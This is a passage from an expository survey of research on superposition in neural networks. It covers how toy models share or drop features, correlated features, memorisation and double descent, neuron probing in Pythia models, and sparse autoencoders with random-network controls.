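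Replacing the list with a hand-designed code, which used five neurons per feature and as little overlap as possible, worked about as well, with a loss of 1.12 times the original. Random codes not adjusted to reduce overlap had losses of up to twice the original. The remaining gap comes from details of the trained weights that the researchers only partly understand. For example, neurons that serve more features tend to have smaller weights.

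These tests are much stronger evidence than the original comparison of losses because they show how the network produces its outputs. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also restored the random 1,000-number embedding, without the direct path that had caused the mixing, and found the same code. It resembles the sparse binary codes that Hänni and colleagues had proposed for computing in superposition. But the proofs for those codes concern on-off inputs, and Shi and colleagues warn that the resemblance does not extend the proofs' guarantees to this network.

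### When a tight layer shares and when it drops

Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic*, found a similar contrast between the two losses in 400 small networks of four widths. They calculated how many features could be active at once with a linear rule still able to detect each feature reliably in the worst case. With the fourth-power loss, this limit rose from 4.5 to 10.5 as the layers widened to 400 neurons. They had predicted 10.8 for the widest layer before training it. With squared error, the limit stayed at 1 as the layers widened. The networks cover only one family of tasks, though, and an untrained random code came fairly close to the fourth-power networks, whose advantage over it shrank from 42% to 18% as the layers widened.

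Squared error leads to dropping features here but produced sharing in the absolute-value network, and the output stage could explain the difference. The absolute-value network ends in a ReLU with a bias, so many of its leaks add nothing to the loss and the lower limit of ½ doesn't apply. The compressed-ReLU network has a linear output, so every leak adds to the loss. But sharing doesn't always require an output ReLU, because Newgas's networks also have a linear readout and learned a shared code under a reweighted squared error. Shi and colleagues therefore advise against concluding that computing features always needs a different loss from storing them.

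A layer with fewer neurons than features is therefore likely to share neurons when the features on each neuron are rarely active together and the resulting interference adds little to the loss. This can happen because a later step removes the interference, or because the loss penalises a few large errors much more than many small ones. When features are often active, or when many small errors add as much to the loss as a few complete failures, the layer tends to give some features their own neurons and drop the rest.

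Width may also affect whether a layer drops features, as Guo and colleagues found in the storage model. It isn't clear how narrow a layer trained to compute with fourth powers would have to be before it did so. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also tried 1,000 features with 500 neurons and again found evenly distributed errors, but that is still only two features per neuron.

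## How correlated features and small datasets change what is shared

In most of the storage experiments so far, each feature switched on independently of the others, and training had an unlimited supply of new examples. But in real data, some features tend to occur together and others rarely do (few paragraphs are in both French and Korean), and the number of examples is finite. Correlation changes which features share a dimension. When the dataset is small, the layer may store the training examples themselves.

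### Features that occur together or exclude each other

The earlier example of two on-off features and one neuron also shows why correlation matters. The table gives the expected total error when each feature is active on 10% of inputs. "Same direction" is McGrath's "confused" solution, in which each output is the average of the two features.

| How the features relate | Drop one | Opposite directions | Same direction |
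|---|---|---|---|
| Never active together | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Independent | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| Always active together | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0 |

Features stored in opposite directions interfere with each other only when both are active, so features that are never active together can share a neuron without interference, even if they aren't rare. In the toy models of *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, anticorrelated features ended up in opposite pairs although they were active on about half of the inputs.

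Elhage and colleagues trained toy models on correlated and anticorrelated features. A single random draw made all the features in a correlated set active or inactive together, but their values varied independently. In an anticorrelated set, only one feature could be active at a time. With two dimensions, anticorrelated features tended to interfere with each other and to point in opposite directions. Correlated features took perpendicular directions if there was room. Otherwise, their directions were as close together as possible, so that the features raised each other's readings instead of lowering them.

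When space was tighter still, correlated features merged. If a layer has one dimension for features a and b, it can store (a + b)/√2 and lose the difference between them. This in effect keeps the feature "a or b is present" and drops the feature "a is stronger than b". Suppose a and b are always active together, with probability p, and their values are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. Merging them then gives an expected error of p/12. Storing them in opposite directions gives p/3, and dropping one of them gives only slightly less than p/3 when p is small.

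In one experiment, Elhage and colleagues used six features in three correlated pairs. When the features were very sparse, they formed a hexagon with the members of each pair side by side. As they became denser, each pair gradually merged, until the solution matched principal component analysis.

A larger model with two sets of correlated features kept the features within each set almost perpendicular, even though the layer as a whole was in superposition. A comment on *Toy Models and Tegum Products* suggests that this happens because interference between correlated features does far more damage, so it is better to remove it and accept more overlap elsewhere. If trained networks did the same, an input that activated only one set would cause little interference. Elhage and colleagues raised this possibility but did not test it outside toy models.

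Correlation also makes separately trained networks more alike. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) compared ten models, each with six features in two dimensions, by correlating their tables of feature overlaps. The average similarity was 0.18 for uncorrelated inputs, 0.47 for correlated pairs and 0.92 for a global pattern of correlation. Researchers could spot polysemantic neurons by checking whether their meanings change from one network to the next if chance decided which features share a neuron, but this check is unreliable if correlations in the data produce the same groupings every time.

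### When interference helps

Prieto and colleagues replaced the artificial correlations with those of real text. After excluding very common words such as prepositions, they took the 10,000 most frequent words in WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Each word is a feature, with a value of 1 if it appears in a block of 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs and 0 if it doesn't, so each block becomes a list of ones and zeros. They trained the ReLU toy model to compress about 1.6 million of these lists. This gave them realistic correlations between features they knew in advance.

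With correlated features, interference can supply part of the right answer instead of being only an error to remove. Before the bias and the ReLU, the reading for feature i is ‖wᵢ‖²fᵢ plus interference from the other features. Suppose m numbers are enough to determine all n features. The best linear code then recovers every feature exactly, so if we measure values relative to their averages, the interference must equal

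(1 − ‖wᵢ‖²)fᵢ.

The simplest case is the two features that are always active together. Each has a squared length of 0.5, so half of its reading comes from itself and half from the other feature.

Text has this property only approximately, so some harmful interference remains, and the ReLU and a negative bias still have to remove it. "Beatles" shows both effects. When it was the only active word, the trained model barely recovered it. In real passages, "Beatles" and the band members' surnames reached an R² above 0.5, and the surrounding words improved the reconstruction of "Beatles" in 81% of the passages containing it. In similar passages without the word, the ReLU and the bias kept its output low. The layer barely represents "Beatles" as a separate feature, and the decoder reconstructs it mainly from the surrounding words. An R² measured on ordinary text therefore doesn't show how much of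 the word itself the layer has stored.

Using correlations in this way also needs much smaller weights. If a ReLU has to filter out the interference, each represented feature needs a direction with a squared length of about 1, which adds up to 10,000 for the whole vocabulary. In the best linear code, the squared lengths add up to only m, which is 200 in a layer of width 200. Weight decay, which penalises large weights during training, therefore favours the code that uses correlations.

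Prieto and colleagues first tested this on 12 artificial "months". For each example, they picked a point on a circle and made the months near it more likely to be active. At widths below 6, the ReLU model arranged the months in a circle, as a linear model does. From 6 to 10, it instead paired months from opposite sides of the year, with each pair sharing a dimension in opposite directions. This adds little error because those months are rarely active together, and six dimensions are just enough for the six pairs. At width 12, each month had its own dimension and the months no longer formed a circle.

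The models trained on Wikipedia behaved similarly. At width 200, words formed clear clusters by meaning, such as verbs, names and sports. The clusters were weaker at width 800 but became clear again when the researchers added weight decay. At width 1,000, the months formed a circle, with "Christmas" and "summer" near the months they occur with. A linear decoder recovered the months with an R² of 0.98 even though none of their directions were perpendicular. "December" helped reconstruct "Christmas", but when all 12 months were present, their contributions almost cancelled.

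Different groups of features lost this structure at different widths. As the layer widened, the months became nearly perpendicular while Roman numerals, which are rarer, still formed an ordered curve.

Even a layer that uses correlations leaves many features out. In a model of width 800, Prieto and colleagues counted 522 words that a linear decoder could recover and another 4,073 that required a non-linear one, using a lenient threshold of 0.5. More than half of the vocabulary apparently fell below that threshold. Words with an R² below 0.3 still formed clusters by meaning, so a word's sensible position among related words is poor evidence that the layer represents that word well.

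### What a circle of months can tell us

Engels and colleagues found that language models also represent the days of the week on a circle, and rotate it to work out which day comes five days after Friday, as *Sky sphere representation in language models* (2026) recounts. Prieto and colleagues showed that a circle can also arise when a layer compresses 12 ordinary features with one direction each, although some researchers took such circles as evidence against the idea that each feature has a single direction.

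Prieto and colleagues also showed that a network can learn a circle without correlated inputs. They trained one to add whole numbers and give the remainder after division by 113, with each pair of numbers appearing only once. It represented each number by sines and cosines, which trace circles. Keeping only those components lowered accuracy from 100% to 94%, while removing them lowered it to 3%. A second network, which learned the compass direction from one American city to another, developed something close to a map. They call features like these sines and coordinates value-coding, because the network uses their numerical values in a calculation. Value-coding features can form patterns like the circle and the map without superposition.

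They suggest telling the two apart by checking whether the arrangement matches how often the items occur together. This would distinguish them for the addition network but not for months in a language model, because months do occur together in a cyclical pattern and the model may also calculate with them. The circular arrangement of months could have started as a by-product of the text and later become useful for calculation.

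Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derived the circle from the statistics of text alone. They assumed that how strongly two months are associated depends only on the interval between them. Shifting every month by the same amount therefore leaves the associations unchanged, so the principal components of the months' word vectors are sines and cosines of the time of year. The slowest sine and cosine pair traces a circle, and the faster pairs add ripples. Their predictions closely matched both word embeddings and the internal representations of a language model.

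The circle survived at moderate embedding sizes even after they removed every sentence that mentioned two months. Their explanation is that the season also affects many other words, and these still link each month to its place in the year.

*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) recovered the same pattern from word counts in 17 million words of Wikipedia. The two largest components traced one lap per year, and the next two traced two. Exact symmetry would make the components in each pair equal in size, but the first pair had sizes of 2.17 and 1.59, so the calendar's symmetry is only approximate in real text.

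Karkada and colleagues' proof assumes that the embedding has enough dimensions to reproduce the statistics in full, so a circle does not show that a layer has too few dimensions. The circle disappeared in the toy model once there were enough dimensions for every month, because that model had to reconstruct each month separately, whereas a word embedding has to reproduce the associations between words. Shi and colleagues therefore advise interpreting such shapes together with the training objective and the statistics of the features.

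According to *Sparse but Wrong* (2025), sparse autoencoders that allow too few active components mix correlated features when estimating their directions, even if the true directions are perpendicular. Some apparent overlap between related features may therefore come from the autoencoder.

### Training examples in place of features

In *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023) dropped the other assumption by training the ReLU toy model on a fixed set of T examples. They used 10,000 independent, equally important features and a width of 2. Each feature was active with probability 0.001, so an example had about ten active features. They rescaled every example to length 1 and used the whole dataset in each of 50,000 training steps.

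When Henighan and colleagues trained a model on a small set of T examples, the feature directions looked disordered, but the activations for the training examples formed a regular polygon with T corners. The layer had stored whole examples the way it would otherwise store features. By the usual formula for capacity, each example had 2/T of a dimension.

Training examples are ideal for sharing because the network processes only one at a time, so they are exclusive, like the never-together features in the first table. Two examples also have only 0.01 active features in common on average.

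A short calculation shows how two neurons can hold so many. Suppose the examples have no active features in common and lie at distance r from the centre, with an angle θ = 360°/T between neighbours. Each output must be correct for its own example and zero for all the others. Suitable biases can achieve this if

r²(1 − cos θ) ≥ 1.

r must be at least 1.2 for five examples, 6.8 for 30, and about 225 for 1,000. Henighan and colleagues point out that T has no upper limit if precision is unlimited, but the weights have to keep growing as T increases. In the trained models, the activation vectors were longest at around T = 30 and then shrank rapidly.

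With a large dataset, by contrast, five of the features formed a pentagon, and the layer barely represented the other 9,995. Most examples contained none or only one of the five features, so their activations formed a pentagon too. The layer did not share its two dimensions among all the features, even with unlimited data and extremely sparse features.

### The peak in test loss

Between about 700 and about 5,000 examples, neither the features nor the examples formed a clear pattern, and the loss on new examples rose before it fell again. Researchers call this double descent in larger networks. Henighan and colleagues repeated the experiment with four random datasets of each size to check that the peak in loss was not due to chance.

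However, the peak in their main experiment was small, with a loss of about 1.01. A network that always outputs zero has a loss of exactly 1, because every example has length 1. The five features in the pentagon account for only 0.05% of an average example's squared length, so even a perfect copy of them would reduce the loss only to 0.9995. The experiment is good evidence that what the layer stores changes, but it gives little evidence of how much memorisation harms a useful network.

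Henighan and colleagues varied the dataset size T and the layer width together, again training four models for each combination. In some regions, either more data or a wider layer made the test loss worse. Optimisation was also more reliable above a width of 3, so the effect isn't just an artefact of using a two-dimensional layer. At width 4, the peak in test loss grew with longer training and with less weight decay, and a weight decay of 1.0 removed it.

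Adam Jermyn, an independent researcher, reproduced the three stages but not their exact positions. His models needed about 20,000 examples to learn the features, and their test loss reached 5,000 in the middle stage. Neither he nor the original team could explain the difference.

Jermyn also found that the point at which features take over depends on how often each feature appears in the dataset. Models with very different levels of sparsity began to learn features once each had appeared about ten times. For p = 0.001, that means 10,000 examples, which lies between the two teams' results. The pattern was less clean in wider layers. Jermyn had also considered whether weight decay eventually prevents the layer from holding more examples, but changing the weight decay did not move the transition.

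In *More findings on memorization and double descent*, Marius Hobbhahn reports a related test with a tenth as many features, each ten times as frequent. The transition came ten times earlier. He also found double descent in a network with a hidden ReLU layer and in one trained with cross-entropy, the loss that language models use.

A layer can store examples and features together. When Jermyn repeated one example five times in a dataset of 30,000, that example replaced one of the five features in the plane. When he repeated more than five examples, the layer stored five of them and no features. He estimated how many repeats an example needs by comparing the benefit of memorising it with the benefit of storing a feature. In a dataset of T examples with n features, each active with probability p, a feature appears about Tp times. An example that occurs R times has about np active features each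 time, or Rnp in total. Memorising the example is therefore better when Rnp exceeds Tp, or R exceeds T/n. In his models, the number of repeats needed was roughly proportional to T/n, with a constant of 0.4, except when T/n was small and they needed more.

Evidence from other networks supports this broad pattern. *Generalization of Diffusion Models Arises with a Balanced Representation Space* (2025) reports that a denoising autoencoder trained on five photographs of faces stored them in the columns of its weight matrix. In *Navigating the Latent Space Dynamics of Neural Models* (2025), image autoencoders with a 128-dimensional bottleneck memorised more when they had less training data. *Random Features Hopfield Networks generalize retrieval to previously unseen examples* (2024) describes a similar change in a classic model of associative memory, which begins to recall unseen examples once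 it has learned the features that compose them.

Olah looked for memorised examples in a classifier of handwritten digits with 512 hidden neurons. A few training images had almost 100 times the typical share of a dimension, and they tended to be odd-looking outliers. Hobbhahn reproduced this closely. The result suggests that the network treats unusual images as special cases, though Olah called the evidence far from conclusive. Researchers know the training examples in advance, so they can run this test on a trained network without first estimating its feature directions.

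## The search for shared directions in trained language models

It is hard to show that a layer of a language model holds more features than it has dimensions without a list of those features. The most direct demonstration would take a set of named features that outnumber the layer's dimensions and find a single decoder that recovers all of them. The features would have to be chosen independently of the decoder, because a method that proposes its own features can return as many as its user asks for. Even if the decoder recovered every feature, the network might not use them. Shi and colleagues grade claims about a feature on six levels, from its presence in the activations to an explanation of the network's computation.

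A model's vocabulary easily meets the first two requirements. The model has a vector for each of tens of thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words) and far fewer dimensions, so the vectors have to overlap. A lookup table can still identify the token at each position. However, the designers chose the tokens and gave each one a vector. It is harder to determine what happens to features that the network learns in later layers, where it can also leave some out.

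### Probing a few neurons at a time

A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a property of the input from a layer's activations. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) restricted each probe to at most k neurons and varied k from 256 down to 1. If one neuron is enough to detect French text, French may have its own neuron, whereas a feature that takes several neurons to detect may be distributed across them.

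"Finding Neurons in a Haystack" tested over 100 features, ranging from parts of speech to programming languages and people's occupations. It used seven models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters from Pythia, a family of language models made by the research group EleutherAI. The study probed layers with a privileged basis, where features are more likely to line up with neurons.

Gurnee and colleagues' best evidence for superposition comes from compound words. "Social security" is two tokens, and its meaning is not obvious from either one. They expected early layers to combine tokens into such units, and there are far more common word sequences than neurons. They chose 21 compounds and looked for neurons that responded to each compound but not to pairs containing only one of its words. Many individual neurons passed this test almost perfectly.

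On a wider range of text, though, the same neurons responded to many unrelated sequences. One neuron in the smallest model responded to "prime factors" but also to part of the phrase "International Coven". Across 10 billion tokens, 16 of its 20 strongest activations were on fragments of German words beginning with "Schönhe". Anyone who looked only at those 20 examples would have wrongly concluded that the neuron was specialized.

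For "social security", they found three such neurons in one layer. Each also responds to other things, sometimes more strongly, but the three share few other triggers. Adding their activations separates "social security" almost perfectly from every other token combination in the data. If each neuron responded to an unrelated 1% of word pairs, only about one wrong pair in a million would activate all three. The 1986 network that mapped spellings to meanings relied on the same principle.

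Word pairs are also unusually easy to store in superposition. Only one pair can end at any given token, so pairs never interfere by being active together.

The weights offer some further support. In an idealised version of this code, a neuron needs large incoming weights and a large negative bias, so that partial matches don't activate it. Gurnee and colleagues multiplied the size of each neuron's incoming weights by its bias and found that the product was unusually large and negative in roughly the first quarter of the layers. This evidence is indirect, because a large negative bias would also suit a neuron that responds rarely and to only one feature.

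I would put more weight on the three neurons than on the bias statistics, but neither amounts to a count.

The 21 compounds are far fewer than the roughly 2,000 neurons in each such layer of the smallest model. The experiment shows that neurons in a trained language model jointly represent features and that a simple sum of their activations can separate one feature from the rest. The claim that features outnumber neurons is an extrapolation from the many other sequences that activate each neuron.

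### Neurons for French, Go and patents

Gurnee and colleagues expected less neuron sharing among features that describe a whole passage, such as its language. These features stay active for many tokens and can occur together with many others, so sharing a neuron would cause more interference. Using probes, they found neurons that seemed dedicated to such features, mostly in middle layers. One responded to French text, another to code in the programming language Go, and a third to documents from the US Patent Office. The Go neuron was active on the word "return" in Go code but not on the same word in other programming languages.

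To test whether a model uses a French neuron, researchers fixed the neuron's activation at zero. In the 70-million-parameter model, which has about 12,000 MLP neurons, this raised the loss on French text by an average of 8%. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, which has about 524,000, it raised the loss by only 0.2%. The loss on other text barely changed. The larger model may spread the processing of French over more neurons, but this comparison doesn't establish that.

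Gurnee and colleagues did not claim to have proved that these neurons are monosemantic. A random sample of text could easily miss a rare second trigger, and the French neuron also responds to French names in other languages. They also show that a high score can mislead. One neuron detected the titles of scientific papers with an F1 score (a combined measure of false alarms and misses) above 0.95, yet titles accounted for fewer than half of its activations, and most of the others were on section headings.

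They also warned that a feature can need several neurons without being in superposition. A model could represent "living female soccer player" with three monosemantic neurons, one each for being alive, being female and playing soccer. A probe would then do well with three neurons but badly with one, as with "social security". All seven models belong to one family and learned from the same data, and the tests covered only features that are either present or absent.

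Larger models needed fewer neurons per feature on average, but the number needed for compound words and parts of speech changed little with model size. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that even small models learn these features, while rarer ones appear only in larger models. If so, small networks leave out some features and share neurons among the rest. Larger models may also split a feature, for example by using different neurons for capital letters in abbreviations, in code and in online shouting. A probe for "all capitals" would then need more neurons in the larger model. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of width, because larger Pythia models also have more layers.

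### How a sparse autoencoder works

A probe can find only features that someone has thought to name. A sparse autoencoder instead proposes its own directions. It takes a layer's activations x and approximates them as

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_N d_N,

where b is a constant vector, each dᵢ is a learned direction of length 1, and fᵢ is the strength of component i. The set of directions is called a dictionary, and its size N is usually much larger than the layer's width. An encoder calculates the strengths in one step:

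fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · (x − b) + cᵢ).

Here eᵢ is a set of weights that detects component i, and cᵢ is its bias. Training adjusts all these numbers to minimise

‖x − x′‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + f_N),

where x′ is the reconstruction. The first term rewards accuracy. The second keeps most strengths at zero, and λ sets the balance between them. Some newer designs drop the penalty and simply keep the k strongest components.

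The penalty makes the autoencoder underestimate the strength of every active component. If a single component of true strength a is active, the loss is (a − f)² + λf, where f is the autoencoder's estimate. This loss is lowest at f = a − λ/2, or at f = 0 if a is below λ/2.

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, applied this method to a transformer with a single layer of 512 ReLU neurons. One of its neurons responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. They collected 8 billion sets of activations and trained dictionaries with 512 to 131,072 components. They focused on one with 4,096. They argue that a typical component has a clear interpretation, and that several have specific causal effects but don't correspond to any single neuron. Barez and colleagues likewise conclude that many such components are substantially more monosemantic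 than neurons.

Bricken and colleagues chose this method after failing to build a model with monosemantic neurons. They had trained networks in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which eliminated superposition, but the neurons were still polysemantic. They explain why with an example in which a single on-off neuron represents four equally common features, A to D. Exactly one feature is present at a time, and a different token follows each feature. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts A's token perfectly but guesses among the other three, for an average loss of ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires for A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, for a loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. The polysemantic neuron gives a lower loss, although no decoder can tell from it whether A or B was present. Language models train on this kind of loss, so a neuron with several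 meanings may be merging features rather than storing them separately.

About eight months later, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, extended the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial model from Anthropic, showing that it could work on a large model. They trained three dictionaries on the residual stream halfway through the model, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million components. Fewer than 300 components were active on an average token, and together they explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. One component responded to both mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, even though the autoencoder was trained only on activations from text.

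### Why the size of a dictionary is not a count

The researchers set the number of components, 34 million, before training, so it is not a count of the model's features. Bricken and colleagues also set their dictionary sizes in advance, and these differed by a factor of 256 for the same 512 neurons.

Counting only the components that ever activate doesn't solve the problem. Templeton and colleagues called a component dead if it never activated in a sample of 10 million tokens.

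| Dictionary size | Dead components | Remaining components |
|---|---|---|
| 1.05 million | 2% | about 1.0 million |
| 4.19 million | 35% | about 2.7 million |
| 33.6 million | 65% | about 11.7 million |

The number of remaining components kept growing with the dictionary, so these runs give no natural stopping point. Training also affects the result, and Templeton and colleagues expected better procedures to leave fewer dead components.

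A dictionary can contain more useful directions than the layer has dimensions even when there is no superposition. For example, a plane might hold two features with perpendicular directions that are sometimes active together, each at strength 1. A dictionary with one component for each feature incurs a sparsity penalty of 2λ on those inputs. A third component, pointing halfway between the two, can reconstruct the same activations alone at strength 1.41, for a penalty of 1.41λ. The autoencoder therefore lowers its loss by learning all three directions, although the layer represents only two features in two dimensions. Each direction has a clear interpretation as the first feature, the second, or both together.

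Splitting can similarly inflate the count of features. Shi and colleagues note that an autoencoder can score well while dividing one of the network's features among several components. So although we would expect a dictionary wider than the layer under superposition, finding one isn't enough to establish superposition.

### Random networks as a control

If an autoencoder's components reflect what a network has learned, they should look much worse when the network has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with its state before training and with versions whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of similar size. As a control, they also fed the trained model random noise in place of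 token vectors, drawing new noise each time a token appeared.

To score a component, a language model wrote a description of what activated it, and a language model then used the description to judge whether highlighted tokens had activated the component. In the largest model, scores for the trained and random networks overlapped, while scores for the noise control were close to chance. In small models, the random networks scored lower than the trained ones. Bricken and colleagues had also found a clear difference in their one-layer transformer, so the test can distinguish trained networks from random ones in some models.

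Components in random networks tended to respond to one or a few tokens in every layer, while those in trained networks became less tied to particular tokens in later layers, as we would expect if those layers represent more abstract properties. The description score doesn't capture this difference because a component that responds to a single word, such as *bank*, is easy to describe accurately.

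Heap and colleagues suggest that text already has a sparse structure, which a random network may preserve or even amplify. A random network can also have superposition, because its tokens outnumber its dimensions and each token has its own direction. Single-token components may therefore be accurate, but they aren't evidence that features were learned. The result makes high scores weaker evidence of learned features, but it does not show that trained models lack superposition.

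### Dictionaries that stay close to random

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, instead restricted what the autoencoder could learn. They first tested four designs on artificial data built from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with 20 active on average. Each autoencoder had 3,200 components and the correct sparsity target. When all features were equally common, three of the designs explained about two-thirds of the variance but found almost none of the features. One of these matched only 3 of the 3,200 features with a cosine similarity above 0.8. The fourth design, which keeps a fixed number of components active on every input, found 99.9% of them.

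With more realistic differences in frequency, the fourth design found 43% of the features and the others found 7% to 9%, almost all of them among the most common. The test was demanding, since by the earlier rule of thumb typical interference is about √(20/100), or 0.45, against a signal of around 1. Still, it shows that an autoencoder can miss rare features that the layer represents, so we can't conclude that the layer dropped a feature just because it is absent from the dictionary.

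They then trained autoencoders with 73,728 components on a layer of Google's language model Gemma-2-2B, whose residual stream has 2,304 dimensions. In one control, they fixed the dictionary directions at random values. In another, they let the directions move but kept their cosine similarity with their random starting points at 0.8 or higher. In a third, they fixed the encoder's weights instead. The table shows the results for one design with about 160 active components per token.

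| Version | Variance explained | Probing accuracy | Editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions kept near random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Directions fixed at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder weights fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Probing accuracy measures how well the best single component predicts a concept such as sentiment, where 0.50 is chance. The editing score measures whether swapping component values changes one fact without disturbing others, such as changing the country Paris is in to Japan while keeping its language as French. The version whose directions stayed near their random starting values scored 0.88 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained version.

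The similar scores don't mean that training adds nothing. In significance tests across layers, models and controls, full training explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons, and did significantly better in 21 of the 30 on probing and 20 on editing. Each control also leaves part of the autoencoder free to learn. With random directions, for example, the encoder can still learn when to activate each component, which is what the probing test measures.

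The 0.8 limit is also fairly loose, since it lets a direction turn by up to 37 degrees. A direction that starts at right angles to a feature can therefore reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with it, whereas two random directions in this layer typically have a similarity of about 0.02. When Korznikov and colleagues tightened the limit to 0.95, which allows a turn of 18 degrees, probing accuracy fell only to 0.64 and the editing score to 0.68. The tests therefore distinguish poorly between good and mediocre directions. Korznikov and colleagues present this as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not of the method itself.

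### When one feature needs two dimensions

Researchers who use probes and autoencoders usually assume one direction per feature. Engels and colleagues challenged this by finding that language models represent the days of the week in a circle. A position around the circle has two coordinates, so no single direction captures it. Barez and colleagues list this work among the evidence against the strong linear representation hypothesis, alongside algorithms that depend on nonlinear transformations and features spread over several interacting subspaces.

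The number of features depends on how we describe them. If we treat the days as seven features, the circle holds seven features in two dimensions, or 3.5 per dimension, which looks like superposition. We can also treat "day of the week" as one feature with two coordinates, in which case the plane holds a single feature and no sharing is necessary. An autoencoder doesn't give a definite count, because a larger dictionary can cover the same circle with more directions.

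Prieto and colleagues' circle of months answers the challenge by showing that a circle is compatible with one direction per feature, but it doesn't show that the weekdays have one each. Superposition doesn't require every concept to have a single direction, but any claim about how many features a layer has depends on what we count as a feature.

### How far the evidence goes in 2026

Barez and colleagues still treat superposition in large language models as a hypothesis, partly because dictionary methods can find interpretable components even when there is no superposition. This is fair for the general claim, though some parts of the claim have better support than others.

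The compound words are good evidence that some early neurons take part in distributed codes for many unrelated features, because the researchers chose the words in advance and the result does not depend on an autoencoder. The evidence that whole layers represent more learned features than they have dimensions is weaker, because it relies mainly on dictionaries whose size the researchers chose. The evidence that a shortage of width causes the sharing is weaker still, because models of different sizes differ in much more than width.

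Word pairs could support a stronger test. Researchers can list thousands of them in advance, more than the number of neurons in a small model's layer, and check whether one readout recovers them all on new text. They could then train otherwise identical models with narrower and wider layers. If the narrower layers still represented the rare pairs but with more interference, that would suggest the pairs share neurons. If the rare pairs disappeared while the common ones stayed clear, the layers would be dropping features instead.

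## Polysemantic neurons in layers with room to spare

Comparing narrow and wide versions of a model is informative only if we know what the extra neurons do. Experiments have found that small networks often have polysemantic neurons even in layers wide enough to give every feature its own neuron, so a shortage of neurons can't be the only cause of polysemanticity. Newgas's network, for example, kept its shared code even with one neuron for each of its 4,950 answers.

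### Features that pick the same neuron

Lecomte and colleagues (2023) showed in *What Causes Polysemanticity?* that two features can end up on one neuron by chance. They call this incidental polysemanticity and present it as a second explanation for polysemantic neurons, compatible with superposition.

A longer write-up of the work, *Incidental polysemanticity*, derives the effect in a variant of the ReLU toy model. The network has n features, at least as many neurons, m, and no biases. Every training input contains exactly one feature, at strength 1. Training adds a penalty to the loss, equal to a constant λ times the sum of the absolute activations in the middle layer. This penalty gives the layer a privileged basis, so we can ask what a single neuron represents.

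The loss is the sum, over all features i, of

(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + the sum over j ≠ i of ReLU(Wᵢ · Wⱼ)² + λ × the sum of the absolute entries of Wᵢ.

The first term pushes each direction towards length 1, the second penalises positive overlaps, and the third pushes every weight towards zero.

The weights start at small random values, so each feature is slightly aligned with every neuron and, by luck, most aligned with one of them. If we ignore interference for the moment, a weight of size w changes at a rate proportional to

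(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)w − λ.

The upward push is stronger for larger weights, but the downward push is the same for all. Suppose λ = 0.01 and the direction's squared length is 0.9. A weight of 0.5 then grows, since 0.1 × 0.5 is more than 0.01, while a weight of 0.05 shrinks. The threshold between growing and shrinking is 0.1. As the direction approaches length 1, the threshold rises, reaching 0.5 at a squared length of 0.98, and larger and larger weights shrink to zero until only one is left. The remaining weight usually belongs to the neuron with the largest initial alignment. Lecomte and colleagues report that noise in the neurons can also cause incidental polysemanticity.

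Interference determines what happens when two features share a neuron. If their weights have the same sign, each feature triggers the other's output, so training pushes both weights toward zero. The smaller one usually reaches zero, and its feature must then be represented by another neuron. If the signs are opposite, the features form an opposite pair like those in the original toy model. They never occur together, so training doesn't separate them, and the penalty is the same as with two separate neurons. Three features can't share a neuron this way, since at least two of them would have the same sign.

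### Counting the collisions

Any two features pick the same neuron with probability 1/m, and there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs. The expected number of colliding pairs is therefore

n(n − 1)/(2m).

With 100 features and 100 neurons, the expected number of collisions is 4,950/100, or about 50. Bringing it below one takes about 5,000 neurons, or 50 per feature. Even then, at least one pair of features collides in about 63% of networks, for the same reason that a small group of people often includes two with the same birthday.

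Only collisions with opposite signs last, and about half of collisions are of this kind. The predicted number of polysemantic neurons is therefore about n²/(4m), or 25 for 100 features and 100 neurons. The researchers tested this formula with 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 neurons. The formula gives 64 polysemantic neurons in the narrowest layer and four in the widest, which has 16 neurons per feature. The trained networks followed this trend, and the constant of 1/4 was fairly accurate.

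Widening the layer reduces the number of polysemantic neurons, but slowly. By the formula, a layer with 10,000 features needs 25 million neurons before we should expect fewer than one to be polysemantic.

How far this applies to other networks is less clear. The middle layer has no ReLU, so one neuron can represent one feature with positive values and another with negative values. A ReLU would set the negative values to zero and so erase the second feature. Most studies of polysemantic neurons concern layers that have such a function, where sharing would have to work differently. *Incidental polysemanticity* suggests that two features could share a neuron if they occur in different contexts and the network uses the context to tell them apart.

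Sharing neurons also causes no interference during training, because no training input contains two features. A commenter on the report predicted that polysemanticity would fall sharply, perhaps to zero, if features sometimes occurred together. The researchers agreed that this needed testing but expected most unrelated features to occur together only rarely. Sharing would then cause little interference, so training would only weakly push features onto separate neurons, and the penalty would also hold back any new weight that started to grow from zero.

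### Equally good networks with different neurons

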